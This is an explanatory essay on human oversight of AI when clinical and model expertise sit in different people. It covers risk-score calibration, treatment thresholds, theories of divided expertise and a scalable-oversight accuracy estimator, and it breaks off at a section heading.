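# Overseeing AI when knowledge of the model and knowledge of the field sit in different people

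## What each person knows, and what has to be decided

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the overseer checks an AI system's outputs and has the power to reject or change them. Doing this well takes two kinds of knowledge. A domain expert, such as a doctor, police commander or biologist, has training in the field where people use the system. A model expert, often a data scientist, understands how the developers built and tested the system and how it can fail. Few people have both kinds of expertise. For example, a doctor knows how a missed diagnosis can harm a patient but may not know that a program's risk scores are too high in her hospital. A data scientist who works there may know about the scores but have no view on which patients should get treatment as a result.

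Medicine offers the clearest cases, because doctors have worked with risk scores for decades. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 systems that were in clinical use or open to the public, nearly all of them intended for clinicians. The most common way of expressing uncertainty, used in 68 systems, was a bare probability such as "risk of X = 70%", with no indication of how certain the figure was. Gray and colleagues entered a made-up patient into one tool, which screens for sleep apnoea (a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep), and got back "30.9%" and "low risk". They point out that, from the screen alone, this could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep.

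A doctor given a model's estimate for a patient needs to know how likely the outcome is, whether the estimate holds for this patient in this hospital, and what to do. The model estimates the likelihood, and a doctor who has examined the patient can sometimes improve on that estimate. Judging whether it holds locally takes outcome records and statistics, so this falls mainly to the model expert. What to do depends on how treatment, or the lack of it, affects people. The doctor understands those effects, and the patient has a say in the decision.

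### Where the doubt in a score comes from

Some of the uncertainty lies in the cases themselves. Two patients with the same age, blood pressure and test results can fare differently, and no model that uses only those facts can tell them apart. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* defines it as the uncertainty that would remain if the model had unlimited training data. Even a sound score of 15% leaves this uncertainty, because about 15 in 100 such patients have the condition and nobody can tell which ones without further information, such as a new test.

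More data does reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack twice, once from 40,830 patients and once from a random 500 of them. For one patient, the model built from 500 gave a risk of 24%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 8% to 58%. Most clinical models output only the single figure, so a doctor would see the 24% but not the interval.

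Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it now meets. Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, compares it to a problem doctors already know, the patient who is unlike the people in the published studies. Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, measured its effects by applying three models from one children's hospital, developed to predict which patients would be back within 30 days, to 835,169 discharges from 47 other American children's hospitals. For two of the models, the predicted risks matched the observed ones adequately at nine of the 47 hospitals, and for the third, at three. Those counts probably overstate the problem, since the researchers looked for statistically significant mismatches, and with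 thousands of discharges per hospital a trivial mismatch can be significant. But their plots for individual hospitals show predicted risks that were clearly too low in some places and too high in another. Performance also declined over time at the hospital that developed the models. For children with no recent admission, the chance that a child who came back had a higher score than one who did not fell from 0.76 in 2016–2018 to 0.65 in 2019, where random scoring would give 0.5.

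Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise a further doubt. Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) note in *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* that slightly rewording the question or changing the settings can change the answer, and that the model's reported confidence also varies.

### Calibration

Carroll and colleagues were checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out positive.

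Calibration is separate from the ability to rank cases from low risk to high, which is what developers usually report. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give an extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the standard measure of ranking would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below any sensible cut-off for cancer surgery. Studies of machine-learning predictors leave out calibration more often than any other measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery.

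When a model's calibration is not reported, users can miss that it overestimates risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British calculators of ten-year heart risk on two million patients. They ranked people almost equally well (0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the other calculator, a version of the American Framingham score, overestimated risk. With the traditional cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the Framingham version 206, a difference that a doctor with only one of the calculators would have no way of noticing.

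The same paper lists the usual causes. The model may have fitted chance patterns in a small data set, it may come from a hospital where the disease is more common, or referral and treatment policies may have changed since it was developed. Clinicians are often the first to know about such policy changes. So although the model expert tests the model on the hospital's own data (local validation), clinicians may have to alert the expert that a test is needed.

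### The action threshold

Suppose the score is right. Whether to act on it still depends on the consequences, and the standard way of reasoning about them goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it. Let B be the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the condition, meaning how much better off that patient is treated than untreated. Let H be the harm of treatment to a patient who does not have it. If the probability of the condition is p, then treating brings B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is

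pB − (1 − p)H

and this is above zero when p(H + B) is greater than H, or in other words when p is greater than

p* = H / (H + B).

This p* is the action threshold, the probability above which acting does more good than harm. It depends only on the ratio of B to H. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless treatments for each needed one.

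The threshold is easy to calculate once B and H are known, but estimating them is harder. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) does this for ADNEX by counting deaths and severe illness per 100 women. It uses 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that is detected and treated, and 5 for a needless operation. The benefit of detecting a cancer, B, is then 80, the harm of a needless operation, H, is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. One of the three myths is that "your statistician can calculate the optimal threshold directly from the data". Someone who had the data but not these estimates might pick the threshold that produces the fewest wrong classifications, which was 31%. The model detects 88% of cancers at that threshold, compared with 98% at 6%, where it also gives more false alarms.

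Clinicians do not all give the same answer either. Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors describe discussions about ADNEX in which clinicians from several countries gave reasonable thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A doctor who uses the 5% threshold accepts 19 needless operations per cancer, compared with 1.5 at 40%. The range partly reflects differences between health systems and partly differences in values (philosophers discuss such choices under the name "inductive risk"). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose thresholds with clinical experts and patient groups before calculating how useful the model is.

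One limit of the formula is that it assumes no further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's sequel, uses two thresholds instead, and between them the doctor should test before deciding. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress a more awkward limit, which concerns scores for events that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The calculation counts the risk of the event twice, because it enters both p and B. For these cases they use a different threshold, which is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. A drug that seriously harmed 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots would be worth giving above a clot risk of 2.5%.

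The threshold method is also a standard for judging decisions, and it poorly describes how doctors make them. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that physicians often misjudge individual risk, do not use the method, and name thresholds that differ from the ones they act on. A doctor who "knows the threshold" is therefore something of an idealisation.

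### A worked example

Suppose the idealisation holds, H is 1 and B is 9, so the threshold is 10%, and a model scores 1,000 patients at 15%. The doctor expects 150 of them to have the condition. Treating everybody should gain 150 × 9 = 1,350 units and lose 850 × 1 = 850, for a net gain of 500, so she treats them.

Now suppose this hospital's scores are twice the true risk. The true rate is 7.5%, so 75 patients have the condition and 925 do not. Treating everybody gains 675 and loses 925, a net loss of 250, so treating nobody would have been better. The doctor chose the right threshold and applied it correctly, but the decision was wrong because the doctor didn't know the scores were inflated. The data scientist knew this from checking the scores against local outcomes, but didn't know the right threshold.

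It is tempting to think that the data scientist, at least, could have raised the alarm alone. But inflated scores do not always lead to a wrong decision, as other values of B show:

| B, when H = 1 | Action threshold | Treating all 1,000 if 15% have the condition | Treating all 1,000 if 7.5% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | −250 | −625 |
| 9 | 10% | +500 | −250 |
| 19 | 5% | +2,000 | +500 |

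If the benefit is 4, the patients should go untreated whether or not the scores are inflated. If it is 19, they should all be treated in either case. The inflation reverses the decision only in the middle row. The data scientist does not know which benefit applies at the hospital, and the doctor does not know whether the scores are inflated.

Once they talk, they can easily fix the problem by either halving the scores or raising the cut-off on the screen from 10% to 20%, but they must not do both. If the data scientist corrects the scores and the doctor, who has noticed too many false alarms, doubles her cut-off without either telling the other, a patient whose true risk is 15% falls below the new cut-off and goes untreated.

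The example is harsh on the model in one respect, because all the patients share a score and so its ability to rank them doesn't count. In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers simulated realistic spreads of risk and found that miscalibration always made a model less useful, but did less harm when the model ranked patients well. A model that overestimated risk could still be worse than treating nobody if the treatment threshold was above the true rate of the condition, as it is in the example (10% against 7.5%). They found that the Framingham version was worse than treating nobody at thresholds of around 20% and higher in a group of British patients, where 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men had a cardiovascular event within ten years.

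When a score is close to the threshold, even the spread around it can matter. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The model's equation gave a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over the model's uncertainty gave 4.7%, which favors no biopsy. A wide spread can also be a reason to get more information before acting.

American heart medicine went through a version of the example in 2026. New guidelines replaced the old risk calculator with a more accurate one, PREVENT, whose estimates are about 40–50% lower, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). Under the old guidelines, doctors recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, from a ten-year risk of 7.5%. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated from national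 survey data that changing the calculator but not the threshold would have meant 10.4 million fewer adults taking statins or being advised to. The committee also lowered the threshold to 5%, which brought about 7.4 million adults back into that group. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, add that treatment is now reasonable from 3%, after a discussion with the patient.

By the formula, a threshold that was right for true risk should not have moved, because a better estimate of risk changes neither H nor B. Lowering it makes sense if 7.5% was partly an allowance for a calculator that overestimated risk, or if the committee had changed its view of the benefit. The published rationale gives some support to both explanations. According to it, a 3% cut-off on the new calculator covers about as many adults as 5% did on the old one, and in trials the benefit of statins exceeded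 the potential harm at ten-year event rates of 3% or more.

### Who puts the two facts together

A guideline committee can take years to decide this, but a hospital that shows its staff an AI model's score needs a standing arrangement. There are four main ones.

The domain expert may decide alone. The doctor in the example would then have to discover by herself that the model's numbers are too high, despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Or a go-between, whom the research literature calls a "knowledge broker", may carry the model's results from its developers to the people who act on them. A good broker would tell the doctor to halve the numbers, but a less good one might pass on the conclusion without the doubts behind it, which organisation theorists call uncertainty absorption. A board with both kinds of expert can settle the calibration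 and the threshold in one meeting, though these may no longer be right if the patients change before the next meeting.

The remaining possibility is a fixed rule for sending an alert or starting treatment above a certain score. Whoever wrote the rule has then answered the doctor's questions in advance, and it is often hard to find out how. About 65 of the systems in Gray and colleagues' review sorted patients into classes, mostly levels of risk, but only 35 papers explained the rule for doing so. Seventeen of those 35 used an arbitrary cut-off, and another 11 chose the one that optimised some statistic. One system labelled every patient below 50% "low risk". If a doctor reads that label as a reason not to treat, she is acting as though the harm of a needless treatment equals the benefit of a needed one.

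## What theories of divided expertise predict

A doctor who sees only the words "low risk" doesn't know the probability behind them or how uncertain it is. Organisation theorists described this kind of information loss long before hospitals had AI. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have studied parts of the same problem, mostly in the case of scientists advising people outside their field.

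### Uncertainty absorption

The term "uncertainty absorption" comes from *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958). In one of the book's examples, clerks edit completed survey questionnaires in several steps to produce printed tables, and readers of the tables can no longer see which answers were doubtful.

March and Simon argue that information enters a specialised organisation through the few people whose work brings them into contact with it, and that nobody else has time to go through it again. Someone who receives a summary can check it against other reports, but otherwise has to rely on her trust in its source. March and Simon conclude that whoever summarises the information, and so absorbs its uncertainty, gains influence over the decision, whether or not they have the authority to make it. They also expect people to summarise more, and closer to the source,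 when the data are complex and the organisation has no good language for them. Both conditions hold for a machine-learning model in a hospital, so on this theory the model expert who turns scores into labels makes part of the doctor's decision.

Suppose, for example, that a model's probabilities are accurate, but the developers show the hospital only a flag, which appears when the probability of disease reaches 20%. The hospital uses the flag for two groups of patients. In group A, the disease is dangerous and the treatment mild, so the action threshold is 5%. In group B, the treatment is harsher and helps less, so the threshold is 30%. These thresholds follow if a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm in group A and 3 in group B, and a needed treatment does 19 units of good in group A and 7 in group B. The table gives the net gain from treating 100 patients at each of four levels of risk.

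| Risk | Flag | Treating 100 patients in group A | Treating 100 patients in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | no | −40 | −270 |
| 12% | no | +140 | −180 |
| 25% | yes | +400 | −50 |
| 40% | yes | +700 | +100 |

A doctor who saw the probabilities would treat the lower three rows of group A and the last row of group B, for a total gain of 1,340. If she follows the flag instead, the total is 1,150, because the group A patients at 12% go untreated and the group B patients at 25% get a treatment that on average does them more harm than good. Moving the flag from 20% lowers the total, to 1,110 at 5% and to 800 at 30%, so 20% is the best single setting here even though it is wrong for both groups.

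A doctor who knew the flag's cut-off and the spread of risks could recover about half of the loss. She would calculate that the unflagged patients in group A have an average risk of 7.5%, above their threshold, and treat them all, bringing the total to 1,250. But a flag usually comes without that information.

However, organisations could hardly work without summaries. March and Simon themselves point out that departments that have to coordinate need an agreed figure, such as an official sales forecast, even if it is shaky. A night nurse with 30 patients may do better with a flag than with 30 probabilities and their intervals. The theory also assumes that the recipient accepts the summary. If doctors ignore the flag, the person who set it has little influence. A chain can also have several summarisers, so it is hard to predict who will gain influence. In the Dutch police, it went to the staff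 who passed on the crime predictions, more than to the data scientists who made them.

### Inductive risk

An obvious remedy is to drop the flag and give the doctor the probability. Philosophers of science argued about a version of this in the 1950s, when the question was whether scientists can leave value judgements to other people. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot ("qua" means "as"). His argument has three premises:

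1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

Scientists therefore make value judgements in the course of doing science. Rudner points out that anyone would demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Choosing a statistical significance level, such as the customary 5%, involves the same judgement, he argues, because it sets how often a researcher is prepared to make a certain kind of mistake. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether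 any of them had put the question in that form.

Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. A data scientist who declares a model "validated" for a hospital takes on this risk. Rudner's argument implies that the amount of testing should depend on what a wrong score does to patients, which the doctor knows better than the data scientist. However, Rudner was analysing what scientific method requires, and he left it to sociologists and psychologists to find out whether working scientists weigh harms this way.

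Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. In his example, the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, so a single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" cannot serve both the veterinarian and the physician. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because the verdict would then be wrong for every less demanding use. The 20% flag has the same problem. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give everyone the probability and let them decide according to their own stakes, or make a separate decision for each use. In the hospital, separate decisions would mean one flag at 5% and another at 30%, which would recover the whole loss if someone gave the developers the right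 thresholds.

Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and the threshold formula divides the work in the same way. Rudner had already objected that anyone who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his view does not much resemble ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

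Rudner's answer has practical consequences for a clinical model. A developer who lets the model display 15% has judged that figure good enough to show. If the true rate in that hospital is 7.5%, the judgement was wrong. Whether to test the model on 200 local patients or 20,000 before switching it on depends partly on how much harm an inflated score would do.

Heather Douglas applied the argument to an earlier stage of research, when the evidence is produced. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she recalls that philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s tried to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims while allowing them in the discovery of ideas. Her earlier paper, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), examines studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who read the same slides of rat liver in different years disagreed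 about how many showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as harmless could leave people exposed to a carcinogen. A researcher who then reports only a probability has already made that choice or accepted the pathologist's.

Similar choices go into the data a model learns from. Suppose that 1,000 patients with the same symptoms include 80 clear cases of a disease and 70 borderline ones. If the people who label the records count the borderline cases as disease, the model learns a risk of 15%; otherwise it learns 8%. With an action threshold of 10%, these patients get treatment only under the first labelling. In principle, the doctor could correct for this by using a higher threshold when the labels include borderline cases, because those cases probably gain less from treatment and so lower the average benefit. But she can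 only do this if she knows how the records were labelled, and most screens don't show that.

Some philosophers accept that Rudner's own argument was flawed but still defend his conclusion. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends it for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by generalising Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results. A data scientist whose hospital wants patients sorted into "low", "medium" and "high" is in a similar position, because he has to decide where "medium" begins, however carefully he thinks in probabilities.

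The best-known defence of Jeffrey's side is that scientists can hedge. Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) argued that they can qualify their claims until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. For the 1,000 patients, the data scientist could report a risk of "8% to 15%, depending on whether borderline cases count". This is honest and tells the doctor about the labels. But her threshold of 10% lies inside the range, so she still can't decide without working out which figure goes with her estimate of the benefit. Hedging leaves the value judgement to the doctor, as Jeffrey wanted, but also gives her some of the statistical work.

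### When the sender and the receiver want different things

So far the model expert has been trying to help the doctor, but a company that sells a model may have other aims. The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between parties whose aims may differ. A sender has information that a receiver lacks. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

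In the usual textbook version, the sender learns a number t, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to t, but the sender wants it to be t + b, so b measures how far their interests diverge. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't verify it. In a hospital, t could be a patient's risk and the action how intensively the doctor treats the patient. The company, as the sender, gets more blame for missed cases than for needless treatment, so it wants slightly more treatment at every level of risk.

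Exact reports then break down. If the doctor believed them, the company would gain by reporting 35% for a patient at 30%. She would learn to subtract five points, the company would add more, and so on. Sobel and Crawford proved that the only messages that survive in equilibrium name a range in which t lies. (An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning.) In the textbook version the widths of the ranges are easy to work out. The doctor responds to each message with the midpoint of its range. At the boundary c between two neighbouring ranges, the company has to be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred action, c + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has width w and the upper one width v, this gives

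c + (v − w)/4 = c + b, and so v = w + 4b.

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. When b is 0.05, at most three ranges fit, with boundaries at about 13% and 47%. The maximum is seven when b is 0.01 and two when b is 0.1. When b is 0.25 or more, the company's messages carry no information. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this form exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

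The theory predicts that a hospital will get coarser information from a seller than from its own data scientist. If b is zero, an exact report is an equilibrium, and the theory gives no reason for information to get lost between a doctor and a data scientist who both want the best for the patient. Any loss would have to come from things the theory leaves out. The doctor may have no time to read the report, the two may lack a common vocabulary, or she may read "15%" as something other than what the data scientist meant. People with a common goal often fail to pool what each of them alone knows, a problem psychologists study under the name "hidden profile". Even with identical interests, there is another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make the messages informative, similar to a ward whose staff have stopped reading alerts.

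Sobel and Crawford assume that the receiver can't verify anything. That is too strong for a hospital, which can compare last year's scores with what happened to the patients. They also give private information to the sender alone, whereas a doctor knows things about harm and benefit that the company does not. Many of the systems in Gray and colleagues' review sorted patients into classes. Sobel and Crawford's result suggests that such vague labels could be a sign of diverging interests, but March and Simon would expect busy people to use them whatever their interests. Comparing models that companies sell with models that hospitals build for themselves could help separate the two explanations.

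### Trusting work that one cannot check

Suppose the data scientist honestly tells the doctor that the scores are twice the true risk. The doctor still has to decide whether to believe it. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that she can rationally believe the claim without having any evidence for it, because she has good reasons to think the data scientist has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig calls this a very odd kind of reason because it doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself.

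Hardwig describes four ways a layperson can fall short of an expert. She has not done the inquiry herself, she may lack the ability to do it, she can't judge the merits of the expert's evidence, and she may not even understand it. He thinks her belief can be rational even if all four apply. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, since nobody can keep up with everything relevant to what they believe. Asking other experts about the first one doesn't free her from dependence, because she then has to rely on them too. Hardwig concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to those she acknowledges as experts.

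This conclusion is awkward for human oversight, which gives the doctor the power to reject a model's output. She should defer to the data scientist about the accuracy of the scores, and the data scientist should defer to her about the harm of treatment. Each is then rational, but nobody has the evidence for the decision as a whole. Hardwig allows that a layperson may think of a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training can accurately assess its worth. For instance, the doctor may notice that most of her high-risk patients turn out to be healthy. The scores could be inflated, or they could be right, because most patients with a score of 15% are expected to be healthy.

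Hardwig calls this kind of trust blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to the word because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking one expert better informed than another. He discusses five kinds of evidence a novice might use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records. The doctor would face such a disagreement if the company that sold the model said it was well calibrated in her hospital and the hospital's data scientist said it was not.

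The doctor will find the arguments themselves hard to assess, because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't determine. She could still notice that the data scientist has an answer to each of the company's points while the company has none to the data scientist's. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can also give. Some of the claims will be about the doctor's own work, which gives her an advantage over Goldman's novice. If the data scientist blames a blood test that the laboratory introduced in March, she can check that herself.

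The doctor might also ask how many other experts agree. Goldman shows that this helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of calling a model well calibrated if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Starting from even odds, one favourable opinion raises the probability that the model is well calibrated to 67%, and a second, independent one raises it to 80%. The probability stays at 67% if the second expert merely repeats the first, or sometimes disagrees but is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. So the agreement of ten hospitals that all rely on the company's own study adds nothing to that study. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Still, the doctor would do well to find out which of the ten hospitals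 ran their own tests.

Goldman sees credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they accept. The doctor can infer from a degree in statistics that its holder is generally competent, but not that the holder has looked at her hospital's data, which is what the dispute is about.

Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The doctor knows that the company wants to keep its contract, which is a fair reason to give more weight to the data scientist, unless the data scientist is promoting a rival model. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to see. One example could be developers'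 habit of reporting how well their models rank patients while leaving out calibration.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Anybody may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which ordinary people there will be able to confirm on the day. Predictions of the risk of readmission within 30 days can also be checked later, because after a month the doctor can see which patients came back.

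However, she needs a lot of patients. If 200 of them have a score of 15%, about 30 should be readmitted, and a count of 15 would be strong evidence that the scores are too high. If she relies on the last 20 such patients she remembers, she should expect three readmissions, but even with accurate scores she would see one or none about 18% of the time. Her impressions are therefore poor evidence, and the person best placed to assemble the records is usually the data scientist whose claim she wanted to check. Treatment can also distort the comparison, because if high scores lead doctors to give a drug that prevents readmissions, fewer patients come back and accurate scores will look too high. Strictly, Goldman's test is about the experts' track records, so she would also need to know how often this data scientist's past warnings had been right, and there may have been only two or three of them.

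Of the five sources of evidence, interests are the easiest for a doctor to use and track records are the most informative, but she can seldom compile a track record without a model expert's help. Goldman calls his conclusion mixed, and ends by asking what kinds of intermediaries could bring the relation between novices and experts closer to justified belief than to blind trust.

### Interactional expertise

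In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a field without practising it. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with those who do the work. Someone who has it might be able to help when some people know the model and others know the field.

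Collins, who had spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, tested the idea on himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins.

If Collins and Evans are right, a doctor or a go-between could learn enough from the people who build models to ask whether anyone has tested the scores on local patients, and to understand the answer, without learning to build models herself. This is encouraging because it is much easier to train a few people to talk with both groups than to find people with two careers. But Collins had far more time to learn than a hospital would give anyone. His test also measured whether he could talk like a physicist, whereas an overseer needs to find faults that nobody has mentioned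 yet. To discover that scores in one hospital are twice the true risk, someone has to go through the records. A go-between who speaks fluently but never looks at the data could even make matters worse, because the doctor might mistake fluency for the checking that she can't do herself.

### The certainty trough

All of these theories more or less assume that the model expert knows where the doubts lie. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study by Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, of how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, partly supports this. The people who produced the accuracy figures were well aware of the uncertainties in them, as were outsiders who distrusted the missile programmes or favoured a rival weapon, such as the bomber. The people in between, who were committed to the missiles but had no direct part in producing the figures, were the most confident. On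 a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, they sit in a dip that MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

In a hospital, the trough, where doubt is lowest, would contain the managers who bought the model and the doctors who rely on it. The model's developers would have more doubts, and so would doctors who resent it. If the hospital chooses its overseers from among the model's enthusiastic users, as it naturally might, they are unlikely to question the scores. The remedy would be to tell these overseers about the developers' doubts.

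For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them, and found a more complicated picture. Producers and users were often hard to tell apart, because several groups contribute to a large climate model and each modeller depends on parts that others wrote. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify a model's shortcomings. Modellers had put years into their models and could become attached to them, while scientists who worked with atmospheric observations were quicker to see where a simulation differed from the real atmosphere.

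Neither study can settle how doubt is distributed among the people who build and use a clinical model. Both rely on what people said about their confidence, and someone who expresses more doubt may not know any better how often the model is wrong. Current AI models resemble Lahsen's case in one respect, since many developers build on other people's data and software. A data scientist may know that few elderly patients were in the training data, while a nurse may have noticed that scores drop whenever staff forget to enter a blood pressure. If Lahsen is right, a hospital that asks only the developers for a list of weaknesses will miss the one the nurse found.

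## A formal method for combining specialists who can each judge only a part

The doctor in the earlier examples knows enough medicine to act on a correct score, but for some questions no single doctor could say whether a model's answer is right, because the possible answers belong to different specialties. *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure a model's accuracy when each specialist can judge only one field. "Scalable oversight" means methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided.

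The method starts from a multiple-choice question with K possible answers, each in a different field, and one specialist for each field. Suppose a patient's illness could be cardiac, pulmonary, digestive or neurological. A computer picks one of the four specialists at random, say the cardiologist, who judges only whether the illness is cardiac. If the cardiologist says yes, that gives the full answer, which researchers call an ordinary label. A "no" is a complementary label, which rules out one answer without identifying the right one. The specialist doesn't need to see the model's answer.

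### From rejections to accuracy

Let A be the model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. Among the questions that received a "no", let q be the share on which the model avoided the rejected option. Calculating q is easy, but it overstates accuracy, because a model can avoid the rejected option and still be wrong.

If the model's answer is right, it can't be the option that the specialist correctly rejected. If it is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options, and because the computer chose the specialist at random, the rejected option is equally likely to be any of them. So the model picks the rejected option in one out of every K − 1 of its wrong answers:

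1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four options and 400 rejections, and the model avoided the rejected option 360 times. Then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Counting gives the same result. The model chose the rejected option 40 times, and a rejection catches about a third of wrong answers, so about 120 of the 400 answers are wrong. The formula is a special case of an identity that *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) derives for training models.

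The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many samples, but multiplying q by K − 1 also multiplies its random error. The variance with n_c rejections is

(K − 1)² q(1 − q) / n_c = (A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n_c.

In the example this is 2.7 × 0.3 / 400, and its square root, the standard error, is 4.5 percentage points. With n_o full labels the variance would be A(1 − A) / n_o. Setting the two equal gives the number of rejections that match n_o full labels:

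n_c = (1 + (K − 2)/A) n_o.

For four options and 70% accuracy, 3.86 rejections replace one full label, so the 400 rejections are worth about 104 full labels. The price rises with the number of options and falls with the model's accuracy:

| Options | Rejections per full label, accuracy 90% | Accuracy 70% | Accuracy 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 12.4 | 41 |
| 16 | 16.6 | 21 | 71 |

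One specialist in K is the right one, so 400 rejections with four options come with about 133 confirmations. Those confirmations alone give a standard error of 4.0 points, slightly better than the 400 rejections. The confirmations give the better estimate whenever accuracy is below 100%, because random selection yields K − 1 rejections per confirmation, and a confirmation, being a full label, is worth more than K − 1 rejections. Yin and colleagues therefore combine the two estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance, which lowers the standard error in the example to 3.0 points. They also derive a maximum-likelihood version, which gives almost the same results.

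### Tests with generated rejections

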